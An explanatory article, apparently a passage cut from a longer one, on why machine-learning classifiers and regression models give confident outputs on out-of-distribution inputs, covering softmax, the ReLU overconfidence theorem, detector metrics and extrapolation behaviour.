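# Outlier inputs to machine-learning models: why models answer them confidently and how to route them separately

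## What an outlier input is and what happens to it in a prediction system

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list. Suppose the list holds only "cat" and "dog", and the developers trained the program on thousands of photographs of those two animals. Given a photograph of an aeroplane, the program still returns "cat" or "dog", because it has no other output, and it may give that answer a high probability. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attributes such errors to partial resemblance: the aeroplane may have the details that separate cats from dogs in the training photographs, even though it looks like neither animal.

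The aeroplane is an outlier input, or outlier, which is an input unlike nearly all the data the model learned from. Most systems used outside the laboratory encounter outliers. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of users uploading selfies to a food classifier. Self-driving cars encounter road scenes that nobody photographed in advance. The problem is not limited to images. A regression model, which predicts a quantity such as a price, returns a number for every input, and a language model returns text for almost any question.

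### From picture to probability

Developers train a classifier on examples labelled with the right answer, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels. This method relies on the closed-world assumption, that future inputs will come from the same source as the training examples. Inputs from that source are called in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are called out-of-distribution (OOD). The assumption almost always holds in the laboratory, because developers usually test the model on a held-back part of the same collection. After release, inputs may come from other sources. A cat-dog classifier's 99% accuracy on held-back photographs measures how well it classifies cats and dogs, and does not show how it will handle a photograph of an aeroplane.

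A neural network computes its answer in layers. The last inner layer produces a list of numbers, the features, which condense the picture into whatever helped to tell the labels apart during training. From the features the network computes one raw score for each label, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of label $k$ and $K$ is the number of labels. The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence. If the aeroplane gets a logit of 1 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", the probability of "dog" is $e^4/(e^1+e^4)$, about 95%. Logits of 101 and 104 would also give 95%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the two logits.

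The formula has no option for "neither", so the probabilities for cat and dog add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. The exponential also magnifies small differences between logits. A gap of 1 gives the class with the higher logit a probability of 73%, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point to the exponential's fast growth as a source of high confidence in wrong answers. They report that a classifier of handwritten digits gave its answers an average probability of 91% on random noise.

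### Five inputs that people confuse

A system that rejects every outlier input will discard good answers, because the model can answer many of these inputs correctly.

An input can be rare but still valid. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the LaPerm, an uncommon breed of cat. The right label, "cat", is on the model's list, and the model may well return it if the LaPerm shares enough with more common breeds. But a model can also fail on rare inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a study of safety engineering, considers a traffic-sign reader for cars sold in Europe. A European sign that appears in only a few training images belongs to the conditions for which the engineers must assure safety, yet the model may never have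 learned it. A Chinese sign lies outside those conditions. An intermediate case arises when developers tune the model for the best overall score and leave it with a gap in its coverage of one particular sign.

Under covariate shift, the inputs (covariates) change, but the correct answers are still on the model's list of labels. The distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, while the probability of each label given the input, $p(y|x)$, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and now runs at night, where it can still be right, but less often. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured such a decline by brightening test photographs for a ten-category classifier. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. The series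 has no clear point at which the photographs stop being in-distribution, and Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training examples themselves are indisputably in-distribution.

The aeroplane is different because its right label is missing from the list, so the model cannot classify it correctly, however good it is. The literature calls this an unseen class or semantic shift. A frog shown to the same classifier is another example.

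An ambiguous input may be ordinary. A photograph of a cat and a dog on one sofa can come from the same source as the training data, and either label would describe part of it. Li and colleagues note that many images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, contain objects from several of them. A model can give a defensible answer for such an image and still be marked wrong if the dataset's label names only another object.

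The last type is an input altered by an adversary. Someone changes the pixels of a cat photograph too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way that makes the model return "dog" with high confidence. The animal is still a cat and "cat" is still one of the model's labels, so a more robust model could get it right. Yang and colleagues classify these inputs as covariate shift, since the picture changes but the correct label does not. Guérin and colleagues treat them separately because of the intent behind them. That seems more useful for anyone defending a system, because an adversary, unlike bad weather, deliberately looks for the model's weak points.

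Of the five, only the unseen class rules out a correct answer from the start. Whether a system should flag the others depends on the job. Li and colleagues would often rather have a model handle noisy images, or scans from a new hospital, than just flag them. Yang and colleagues allow for the opposite in high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a developer may want the model to refuse anything that departs from its training data. Guérin and colleagues would ignore where an input comes from and consider only whether the model gets it wrong. This definition is cleaner, but it depends on the particular model, so retraining the network also changes which inputs it should refuse.

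### Which label, or no label at all

The classifier could return 50% cat and 50% dog for both the sofa photograph and the aeroplane. That output is a fair summary of the sofa photograph, which contains both animals, but for the aeroplane it is an accident of the image's features. A slightly different aeroplane might come out at 95% dog.

Li and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty that this output conflates. Label uncertainty is doubt about which label on the list is right. OOD uncertainty is doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution, which for an unseen class amounts to doubt about whether any label fits. The softmax output reflects label uncertainty. Its 95% is best read as the chance of a dog *given that* the picture shows a cat or a dog. If the chance that it shows either animal is only 1%, the chance of a dog is 0.95 × 0.01, just under 1%. The classifier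 never computes the chance that the picture shows either animal, yet many detectors use label uncertainty as a stand-in for it. Li and colleagues regard this as a basic mistake.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two related lines of research that concern whether a predicted label is correct. In selective classification, a model abstains when its confidence is too low. Misclassification detection looks for wrong answers on in-distribution inputs. Both would help with a blurred cat, but neither is designed to detect inputs like the aeroplane.

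### A crowded vocabulary

Statisticians wrote about "discordant observations" in the 19th century, and several research communities have since studied unusual inputs under different names. Ruff and colleagues report one way to distinguish the terms. If cats are the normal case, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution, a LaPerm is an outlier because it is a rare draw from the same distribution as the other cats, and a new cat breed is a novelty because the distribution has changed. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) makes the same distinctions with horses, where a zebra is an anomaly and the small Falabella breed is an outlier. It also notes that many studies use the terms interchangeably. Ruff and colleagues do too, because they consider the methods for detecting all three essentially the same.

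Yang and colleagues grouped the research fields that deal with outlier inputs by the kind of shift researchers want to detect, whether the normal data form one class or several, whether the system must also classify the normal inputs, and whether it has all the data from the start.

| Field | What it looks for | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Any departure from a defined normal, such as a scratch on a product | Treats all normal data as one group |
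| Novelty detection | Classes absent from training | Keeps the finds as material for further learning |
| Open set recognition | Classes absent from training | Must also classify the known classes correctly |
| OOD detection | Mainly classes absent from training | Same task as open set recognition, with a wider range of methods; tests usually take the outliers from another dataset |
| Outlier detection | Odd members of an existing collection | Has every observation at hand; often serves to clean data |

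Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper coined the term "OOD detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Yang and colleagues date the term to 2017, when Hendrycks and Gimpel presented the paper at a conference. Its meaning has never quite settled, and the thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers reserve it for entirely new classes, while others include changes of style or context.

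Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, found that some of the five fields had merged or become inactive, leaving OOD detection and anomaly detection as the demanding problems. The change came from models that link pictures with text, especially CLIP, which can sort pictures into any class names a user types in. In a count of papers at leading venues up to June 2024, they found none on open set recognition with such models; its test set-ups had moved into OOD detection. CLIP learned from such a broad range of images that being unlike the training data is a poor guide to whether an input fits the task, so an input now counts as OOD when it matches none of the class names the user supplied. If the user typed "cat" and "dog", a picture of an aeroplane is OOD even if CLIP was trained on many aeroplanes.

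### The four parts of a system that routes outliers

A classifier on its own sends every answer onward. To treat outliers separately, a system needs the model and three further parts. A detector computes an outlier score $s(x)$ for each input, higher when the input looks less like the training data. A threshold $t$ divides the scores. A fallback handles whatever lies above the threshold: it may be a person, a simpler rule, another model, a safe stop, or just a refusal to answer. The rule fits on one line:

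$$\text{if } s(x) \le t, \text{ use the model's answer; otherwise send } x \text{ to the fallback.}$$

With a threshold of 0.6, the system sends an aeroplane with an outlier score of 0.8 to a person. The model still labels it "dog", but the system withholds that answer. An aeroplane that scores 0.5 is a missed outlier, and the system returns its wrong label as a normal answer. A cat in strange light that scores 0.7 is a false alarm, which takes someone a moment to check. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more outliers through. Developers usually choose it with a calibration set, a collection of ordinary examples that they kept out of training.

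Hodge and colleagues call a detector a filter if it sits inside the model and reuses the model's features or logits, and a wrapper if it is a separate program around the model. A filter takes less compute, but its quality depends on the model's. In either case, they insist that detection is more than an extra feature, because a flag is useless unless the surrounding system can raise an alarm and redirect a decision in real time.

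### Scoring the detector

Hodge and colleagues also ask engineers to write the requirement for a detector in numbers, since nobody can test for "a robust OOD detector". Research papers mostly report two. Ten made-up inputs are enough to work out both:

| Input type | Outlier scores |
|---|---|
| Five ordinary inputs | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Five outliers | 0.25, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

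AUROC is the chance that a random outlier gets a higher score than a random ordinary input. The ten inputs form 25 pairs of one outlier and one ordinary input. The outlier at 0.25 beats three ordinary inputs, the one at 0.50 beats four, and the other three beat all five, which makes 22 wins out of 25 and an AUROC of 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. (The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which traces the detector's hits and errors as the threshold moves.)

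FPR@95 is the share of outliers that are accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. With only five ordinary inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be 0.60. The outliers at 0.25 and 0.50 are then accepted too, which makes FPR@95 40%. FPR stands for false positive rate, which can mislead because the ordinary inputs are usually treated as the "positives", so a false positive here is a missed outlier, not a false alarm.

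The same detector looks good on one measure and poor on the other, largely because of one awkward ordinary input. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 turns that input into a false alarm but reduces the missed outliers from two to one. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a weak guide to performance at any one threshold. It also does not account for how common outliers are, so Hendrycks and Gimpel reported a second kind of curve alongside it.

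Their digit classifier's confidence was not a trustworthy probability, but it was still useful for detecting outliers. The classifier was 91% confident on random noise, on average, but its confidence on real digits tended to be higher still. Ranking inputs by confidence, with low confidence as the sign of an outlier, therefore separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90.

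## Why a classifier can be most confident where it has no data

A classifier's confidence can rise as an input moves away from the training data, even when every calculation behind it is correct. In a simple example, the input is one number, x, and there are two equally common classes, A and B. Values from A follow a bell curve centred on +1, and values from B follow one centred on −1. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1.

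At any x, the height of A's curve is proportional to $e^{-(x-1)^2/2}$ and the height of B's to $e^{-(x+1)^2/2}$. The logarithm of their ratio gives the exact log-odds of A against B:

$$\log\frac{p(A|x)}{p(B|x)} = \frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2} = 2x$$

In a two-label softmax, the log-odds of label A are its logit minus the other label's logit. When this difference is 2x, the probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, which is 0.5 at x = 0, 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.999999998 at x = 10.

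But x = 10 lies nine standard deviations from the centre of A, the nearer class. A's curve is about 400 million billion times lower there than at its peak, so a value of 10 almost certainly came from somewhere else, such as a third class or a broken sensor. B's curve is about 485 million times lower than A's at that point, and the confidence depends only on this ratio. Like the cat-dog classifier's softmax, the formula has no term for an input that belongs to neither class.

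### What training leaves open

Developers usually train a classifier by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which averages a penalty over the N training examples:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Here $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y_i$ of training input $x_i$. A million training examples drawn from the two bell curves would probably include none above 6, so the model's output at x = 10 has no effect on the loss. Two classifiers that agree on the training inputs have the same loss, even if one is nearly certain at x = 10 and the other gives 50%.

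Where there is no training data, the form of the model determines the output. A logistic regression for the two curves is $1/(1+e^{-wx})$, with a single weight w. Training on examples that lie nearly all between −4 and 4 moves w towards 2, and the same w then determines the output at x = 10. A neural network has far more weights, but it also uses the weights fitted to the training examples for every other input.

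The loss also pushes the model towards extreme confidence on the training examples. The penalty falls from 0.105 to 0.010 as the probability of the right label rises from 90% to 99%, and it keeps falling up to 100%, so training tends to widen the gaps between logits. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median confidence above 0.99999 on evaluation images for a classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. For CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, the median was 0.994. These figures are for ordinary images, but the same weights also process outliers.

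### The theorem for ReLU networks

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a large family of neural networks, behave like the two bell curves. They are named after the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The family includes networks with convolutions, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling.

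The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each unit computes a weighted sum and then applies the ReLU, so for a given input the unit is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network is a chain of weighted sums, and such a chain reduces to one weighted sum plus a constant. The logit of label k is then

$$z_k(x) = v_k\cdot x + a_k$$

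where $v_k$ is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, and $a_k$ is a constant. The pattern, and with it the slopes and constants, changes from one region of the input space to the next. A network with finitely many units has finitely many regions. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it.

If we multiply almost any input x by a growing number α, the inputs αx move outwards along a ray from the origin, crossing from region to region. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot re-enter one it has left. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some distance the ray stays in a single one.

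In that last region, the gap between the label with the fastest-growing logit, k, and any other label l is

$$z_k(\alpha x)-z_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k-v_l)\cdot x + (a_k-a_l)$$

The first term grows in proportion to α and the second is fixed. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_k}$ gives

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k}e^{-(z_k-z_l)}}$$

As the gaps grow, the terms in the sum shrink to zero and the confidence approaches 1. For example, with two labels and a gap of 0.5α, the confidence is 73% at α = 2, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20.

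The theorem's one condition is that no two labels have identical slopes in the same region. If two did, the gap between them would stay constant however far out the input lay. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine identical slopes in a normally trained network and know of no way to enforce them during training. The word "almost" allows for the rare directions in which two labels tie for the fastest growth.

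Developers often treat overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T. Confidence still approaches 100% as α grows, only more slowly. With T = 10, the gap of 0.5α becomes 0.05α, so the network reaches 99.995% at α = 200 instead of 20. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because the network gives these outliers high confidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that the architecture causes the problem and that no adjustment of the outputs can remove it.

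*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) shows that increasing a single feature while leaving the others unchanged can produce the same limit. One feature might become extreme in this way if a clerk typed a patient's laboratory value in the wrong unit. This version of the result needs a stronger condition: in the outermost region, every logit must depend on that feature, and no two logits may depend on it equally.

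Ulmer and Cinà also examined two popular ways of measuring uncertainty by comparing several predictions. An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, and Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off. They proved that four common measures of uncertainty settle at fixed values as the feature grows, for both methods as well as for single networks. The fixed value may be fairly high if the networks disagree, but it stops responding to distance, so an input a thousand times further out gets about the same uncertainty score.

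### Models whose confidence falls with distance

Overconfidence far from the data is not inevitable. A radial basis function (RBF) network compares the input with stored examples, and the influence of each example fades with distance:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} c_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$$

Here $x_l$ is a stored training example, $c_{kl}$ is its weight for label k, and γ sets how fast its influence fades with distance. Far from every example, all the logits approach zero, so the softmax gives each of the K labels a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculated how far away an input must be for the probabilities to be nearly equal. For example, with ten labels, γ = 1 and weights that differ by at most 10 in total between any two labels, every probability lies between 9% and 11% once the input is at least about 2.2 units from the nearest training example.

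They called a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, found one by adding the term that the two-bell-curve formula lacks. Their model estimates two densities, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ for ordinary inputs and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ for outliers, and combines them with the classifier's own probability $p(k|x,\text{in})$:

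$$p(k|x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k|x,\text{in}) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

The number λ is the frequency of outliers relative to ordinary inputs. The formula returns roughly the classifier's probability where ordinary inputs are far more likely than outliers, and roughly 1/K where outliers are far more likely.

In the example with two bell curves, suppose the outliers follow a much wider bell curve, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and λ = 1. The confidence at x = 1 falls slightly, from 0.88 to 0.82, while at x = 10 it falls from near-certainty to 0.5. A is still the more probable label at both points, because the correction changes the confidence but not the ranking of the labels.

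The method needs a description of outliers before any have arrived. Meinke and Hein fitted theirs to 80 Million Tiny Images, a large, varied collection of small pictures. They proved that the confidence tends to 1/K far from the training data if the bell curves describing the outliers are wider than those describing the ordinary inputs. They could also certify low confidence for every image within a certain distance of a given noise image. When they searched those certified areas for the images that other detection methods would rate most ordinary, every other method failed on at least one dataset.

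A Bayesian network treats its weights as uncertain, usually with a bell curve around each one, and averages its predictions over the possible weights. Far from the data, the logit gap still grows with α, but so does the uncertainty about the gap. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) shows that, with two labels, the confidence therefore tends to a constant below 100%, which may still be well above 50%. Treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain is enough for a similar guarantee, according to *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020).

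### Confidence on real and artificial pictures

Hein and colleagues trained classifiers on four image collections and measured their average confidence on other pictures. They also tried two training methods meant to lower confidence on outliers. In the first, half of each training batch was noise, and the loss penalised the classifier for giving any label a high probability on that noise. The second, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), searched around each noise image for the variant on which the classifier was most confident and penalised its confidence there instead. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

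The table gives the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 classifiers. With ten labels, the lowest possible value is 0.1.

| Test images | Standard training | Training on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ordinary inputs) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (the SVHN collection) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
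| Noise altered to raise the confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

After standard training, the classifier was on average less confident on outliers than on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but its confidence separated the two poorly. A threshold that accepted 95% of the photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers and 82% of the noise. The classifier's average confidence on the altered noise was 1.000, higher than on the photographs, although the altered noise looked nothing like them.

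ACET cured the noise problem at no cost in accuracy: the error rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.44%, against 8.87% after standard training. It also helped with house numbers, which were not in its training data. But the average confidence on CIFAR-100 stayed at 0.764, and the share of those images that passed the threshold barely moved, from 71.5% to 71.1%. Hein and colleagues observed that confidence is harder to reduce when the outliers resemble the training images in structure, and photographs of other objects resemble CIFAR-10 far more than noise does. (Outlier exposure, a method developed at about the same time, trains on real photographs instead of noise.)

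After standard training, the digit classifier had an average confidence of 49% on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, but the *Supplement to "Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data"* shows one that it labelled "2" with 99.60% confidence. After ACET, its highest confidence on any of these photographs was 40.41%.

Hein and colleagues then tested the theorem by multiplying noise images by a growing factor α until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for handwritten digits, 28.1 for house numbers, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. ACET raised the median for CIFAR-10 to 45.3 but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. At best, ACET can increase the α needed to reach high confidence, because it changes the network's weights but the network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies.

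### Where the theorem stops

The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel brightness has a maximum, so most of the scaled noise images were not valid pictures. Although the theorem does not guarantee overconfidence on valid images, such failures are easy to construct. Hein and colleagues forced the pixels back into the valid range and measured the confidence again. All four standard classifiers still had a confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. After ACET, the share fell to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 but only to 50.2% for house numbers.

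Confidence is a better guide to unfamiliar photographs than to these artificial images. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) argues that simple diagrams with one or two input dimensions are misleading about deep image networks. It reports that confidence alone separates unfamiliar pictures from ordinary ones with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99, depending on the dataset and network. Methods designed to measure uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05.

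One explanation for lower confidence on unfamiliar pictures is that a network learns filters for the shapes that separate its training labels. A picture without those shapes tends to produce small features in unusual combinations, and both usually lower the confidence. The size of the features matters because each logit is the product of the length of the feature vector, the length of the label's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. Shrinking the features therefore shrinks all the gaps between the logits, much as a higher temperature would.

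The arrangement of the labels in feature space also affects how easily outliers can be detected. Pearce and colleagues trained networks on three handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. They fixed the last layer's weights in various arrangements, some deliberately poor. Accuracy on digits was about 99.5% throughout, but clothing was easy to detect only when the labels' weights pointed in evenly spaced directions or the network learned its own weights. Ordinary training produces roughly even spacing.

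When confidence did fail on unfamiliar pictures, Pearce and colleagues attributed it less to extrapolation than to overlap, where an outlier's features fall among those of the training images, as with the aeroplane that shares details with dogs. Their finding is compatible with the theorem because Hein and colleagues move "far" from the data by multiplying the numbers in the input, while Pearce and colleagues do so by changing what the picture shows. Overlap seems the more pressing problem for photographs. The theorem matters more for data such as sensor readings or laboratory values, where a faulty entry can be a thousand times too large.

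Layer normalisation also limits where the theorem applies. It subtracts the mean of a layer's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so the result stays the same if all the numbers become ten times larger. This stops the growth that the theorem depends on. Batch normalisation does not stop it, because after training it uses stored averages. That makes it a fixed linear step, so the network stays piecewise linear.

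Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analysed infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on regression problems. They studied the network's output averaged over the random weights with which training starts. Without layer normalisation, this average grows without limit for some training sets. With one layer-normalisation layer anywhere in the network, it stays within a fixed bound for every input.

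The guarantee has limits. Real networks have finite width, and the bound grows with the number of training examples, so it may be very loose. Ziomek and colleagues also proved that, even with the layer, some weight settings minimise the training loss and still allow unlimited outputs, so the guarantee depends on how training reaches its solution. A classifier with bounded logits can also still be highly confident, because a bound that permits a gap of 10 between two logits permits a confidence of 99.995%.

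### How regression models continue beyond their data

A regression model has no softmax, so its raw output shows directly how the model behaves outside the training range. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on various curves and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range, along rays from the origin. The R² (the share of the variation that a line accounts for) was always above 0.99. A network with a finite number of linear regions must eventually become linear along each ray, but Xu and colleagues found that this happens almost at once. Their proof covers infinitely wide networks with two layers, but the experiments gave the same result for other depths and widths.

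A straight continuation is correct if the true relationship is a straight line and the training data cover every direction from the origin. When one input stayed constant throughout training, the networks extrapolated badly even on linear problems. ReLU networks can also continue some bent functions. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of |x|, which consists of two straight pieces that a ReLU network can learn from a limited range and continue with almost no error.

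Rocha and colleagues trained small networks on the curve x² between −3 and 3, and the networks departed from the curve outside that range. The curve's slope at x = 3 is 6, so a ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. At x = 10 this gives about 51, while the true value is 100. A network of sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

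Each unit of GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, flattens out on one side. A network usually contains units that flatten on opposite sides, so its output can still grow in both directions. Of the 15 GELU networks that Rocha and colleagues tested, 14 grew without limit in both directions. At x = 200, one of them returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Ulmer and Cinà had left open whether their results extend to GELU classifiers. The regression result suggests that they might, since linear growth in the logits drives the theorem, but it is not a proof.

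A decision tree sorts inputs into groups with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is x above 2.9?", and returns the average training value of the group the input lands in. Every input above the highest cutoff lands in the same group. A tree trained on x² for x up to about 3 therefore returns about 9 at both x = 10 and x = 10,000.

A Gaussian process predicts a weighted combination of the training values:

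$$m(x) = k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}\,y$$

Here X is the set of training inputs, y holds their values, and the kernel k measures the similarity of two inputs. With the usual kernel, similarity fades with distance, so the prediction far from the training data returns to a default set in advance. If the model is trained on x² for x between −3 and 3, and the default is the average of the training values, which is 3, the model predicts about 3 at x = 10.

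| Model trained on x² between −3 and 3 | Behaviour beyond the data | Prediction at x = 10 (true value 100) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Continues in a straight line | About 51 |
| Sigmoid network | Levels off | 20 to 23 |
| Decision tree | Holds the last value | About 9 |
| Gaussian process with a fading kernel | Returns to the default | About 3 |

The ReLU network comes closest here only because x² keeps rising. Ziomek and colleagues trained models on proteins with a small surface area and tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation, whose outputs level off, reached an R² of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for a standard ReLU network and 0.27 for XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. All of them had scored about 0.6 on proteins of familiar size, so that test did not show which would fail on larger ones. Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim about unlimited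 growth to networks with neither normalisation nor a limit on the output, because some networks with many inputs drift towards the average answer instead.

The choice of kernel matters as much for a Gaussian process as the choice of unit does for a network. An infinitely wide trained network is, on average, equivalent to a Gaussian process with a particular kernel. Without layer normalisation, that kernel grows with the size of the input instead of fading, and the prediction can grow with it. A Gaussian process with a fading kernel also helps with handling outliers because it returns a standard deviation with each prediction, and this standard deviation increases away from the data until it reaches its default value. The other three models in the table return only a number, so nothing in their output shows that 51 or 9 is a guess.

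## When networks fall back on the average answer instead

On unfamiliar data, a network that takes thousands of numbers at once, such as the pixels of a photograph, often behaves more like the Gaussian process, which returns to a default, than like the ReLU network in the x² example. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that these networks' predictions tend to move towards one fixed answer as the inputs become less like the training data. This answer is close to the best one the network could give without seeing the input.

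### The best answer without an input

Kang and colleagues call this answer the optimal constant solution. It is the constant c with the lowest average loss over the N training labels $y_i$:

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(c, y_i)$$

The inputs do not appear in the formula, so the constant depends only on the labels and on the loss L.

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the constant is the share of each label in the training data. CIFAR-10 has equally many pictures in each of its ten categories, so its constant is 10% for every label. For a regression model trained with squared error, the constant is the average of the training values. A Gaussian regression model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each input, and its training minimises

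$$\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

A Gaussian model falls back on the mean and standard deviation of all the training values. If those values were the ages 20, 40 and 60, a model trained with squared error would fall back on 40, and a Gaussian model would fall back on a mean of 40 with a standard deviation of about 16.

The average answer is cautious when it gives every label 10%, but not when one label dominates the training data. If 99% of the payments in a fraud detector's training data were legitimate, the average answer is 99% "legitimate". A detector that fell back on it would pass a very strange payment with 99% confidence.

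### Eight datasets and a measure of shift

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on less familiar versions of the same tasks.

| Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same kinds of picture with noise and other corruptions |
| ImageNet photographs | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| Product pictures of furniture | Clip art, artworks and ordinary photographs |
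| Living things (17 classes) | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| Objects (26 classes) | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |
| Skin lesions | Lesions of patients in other countries |
| Faces labelled with age | Blurred faces |

The image networks were convolutional, and the one for reviews was DistilBERT, a small transformer. Lesions and faces have continuous labels, so the networks trained on them used the Gaussian loss. The others used cross-entropy or squared error.

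Kang and colleagues measured how far each test set had shifted by training a second, simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. They then averaged the probability this classifier gave to each test input being from the test set. An average of 0.5 means the classifier could not tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it always could. They also measured how far the network's predictions were from the constant. This distance shrank as the shift grew, and the trend was fairly consistent across the losses, network types and types of shift.

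With balanced labels, a classifier would also approach its constant if all its outputs shrank toward zero, because equal logits give equal probabilities. The Gaussian models are evidence against that simpler explanation, because their predicted variance increased with the shift, as the constant requires.

The experiment covers only covariate shift, where the network could always give the right answer, so it did not test pictures like the aeroplane. The Amazon result needs some caution because Kang and colleagues strengthened the shift by keeping only reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone may have brought the predictions closer to the constant. The paper also points out that, under its measure of shift, a test set can be easy to recognise without being difficult to classify. A set of only black cats, all taken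 from the training data, might score close to 1 even though the model classifies them all correctly.

Each result is also an average over a whole test set, and the movement towards the constant may mostly be small. In the tests by Hein and colleagues, for example, the CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on classrooms fell only about a quarter of the way from its level on ordinary pictures to the constant of 10%. On noise it fell 15% of the way, while the digit classifier's confidence on greyscale photographs fell more than half the way.

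A 2025 experiment also suggests that networks are often far from giving every unfamiliar input the same answer. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to estimate age from faces with four ethnicity labels and tested them on faces with a fifth. The best network's R² fell from 0.68 on the familiar groups to 0.47 on the new one. A model that gave every face in the new group the same age could not have scored above 0, so the network's estimates still depended heavily on the face.

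### How unfamiliar features fade

Each layer multiplies the features it receives by a matrix of weights and adds biases, which are the same for every input. After training, the weights respond strongly to a few combinations of features and weakly to the rest. Suppose a unit receives two features and has the weights (2, 0). A typical training input gives it features such as (3, 1), and the unit computes 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6. An outlier gives it (1, 3). These features are just as large overall, but the unit computes only 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2, because the larger feature has a weight of 0.

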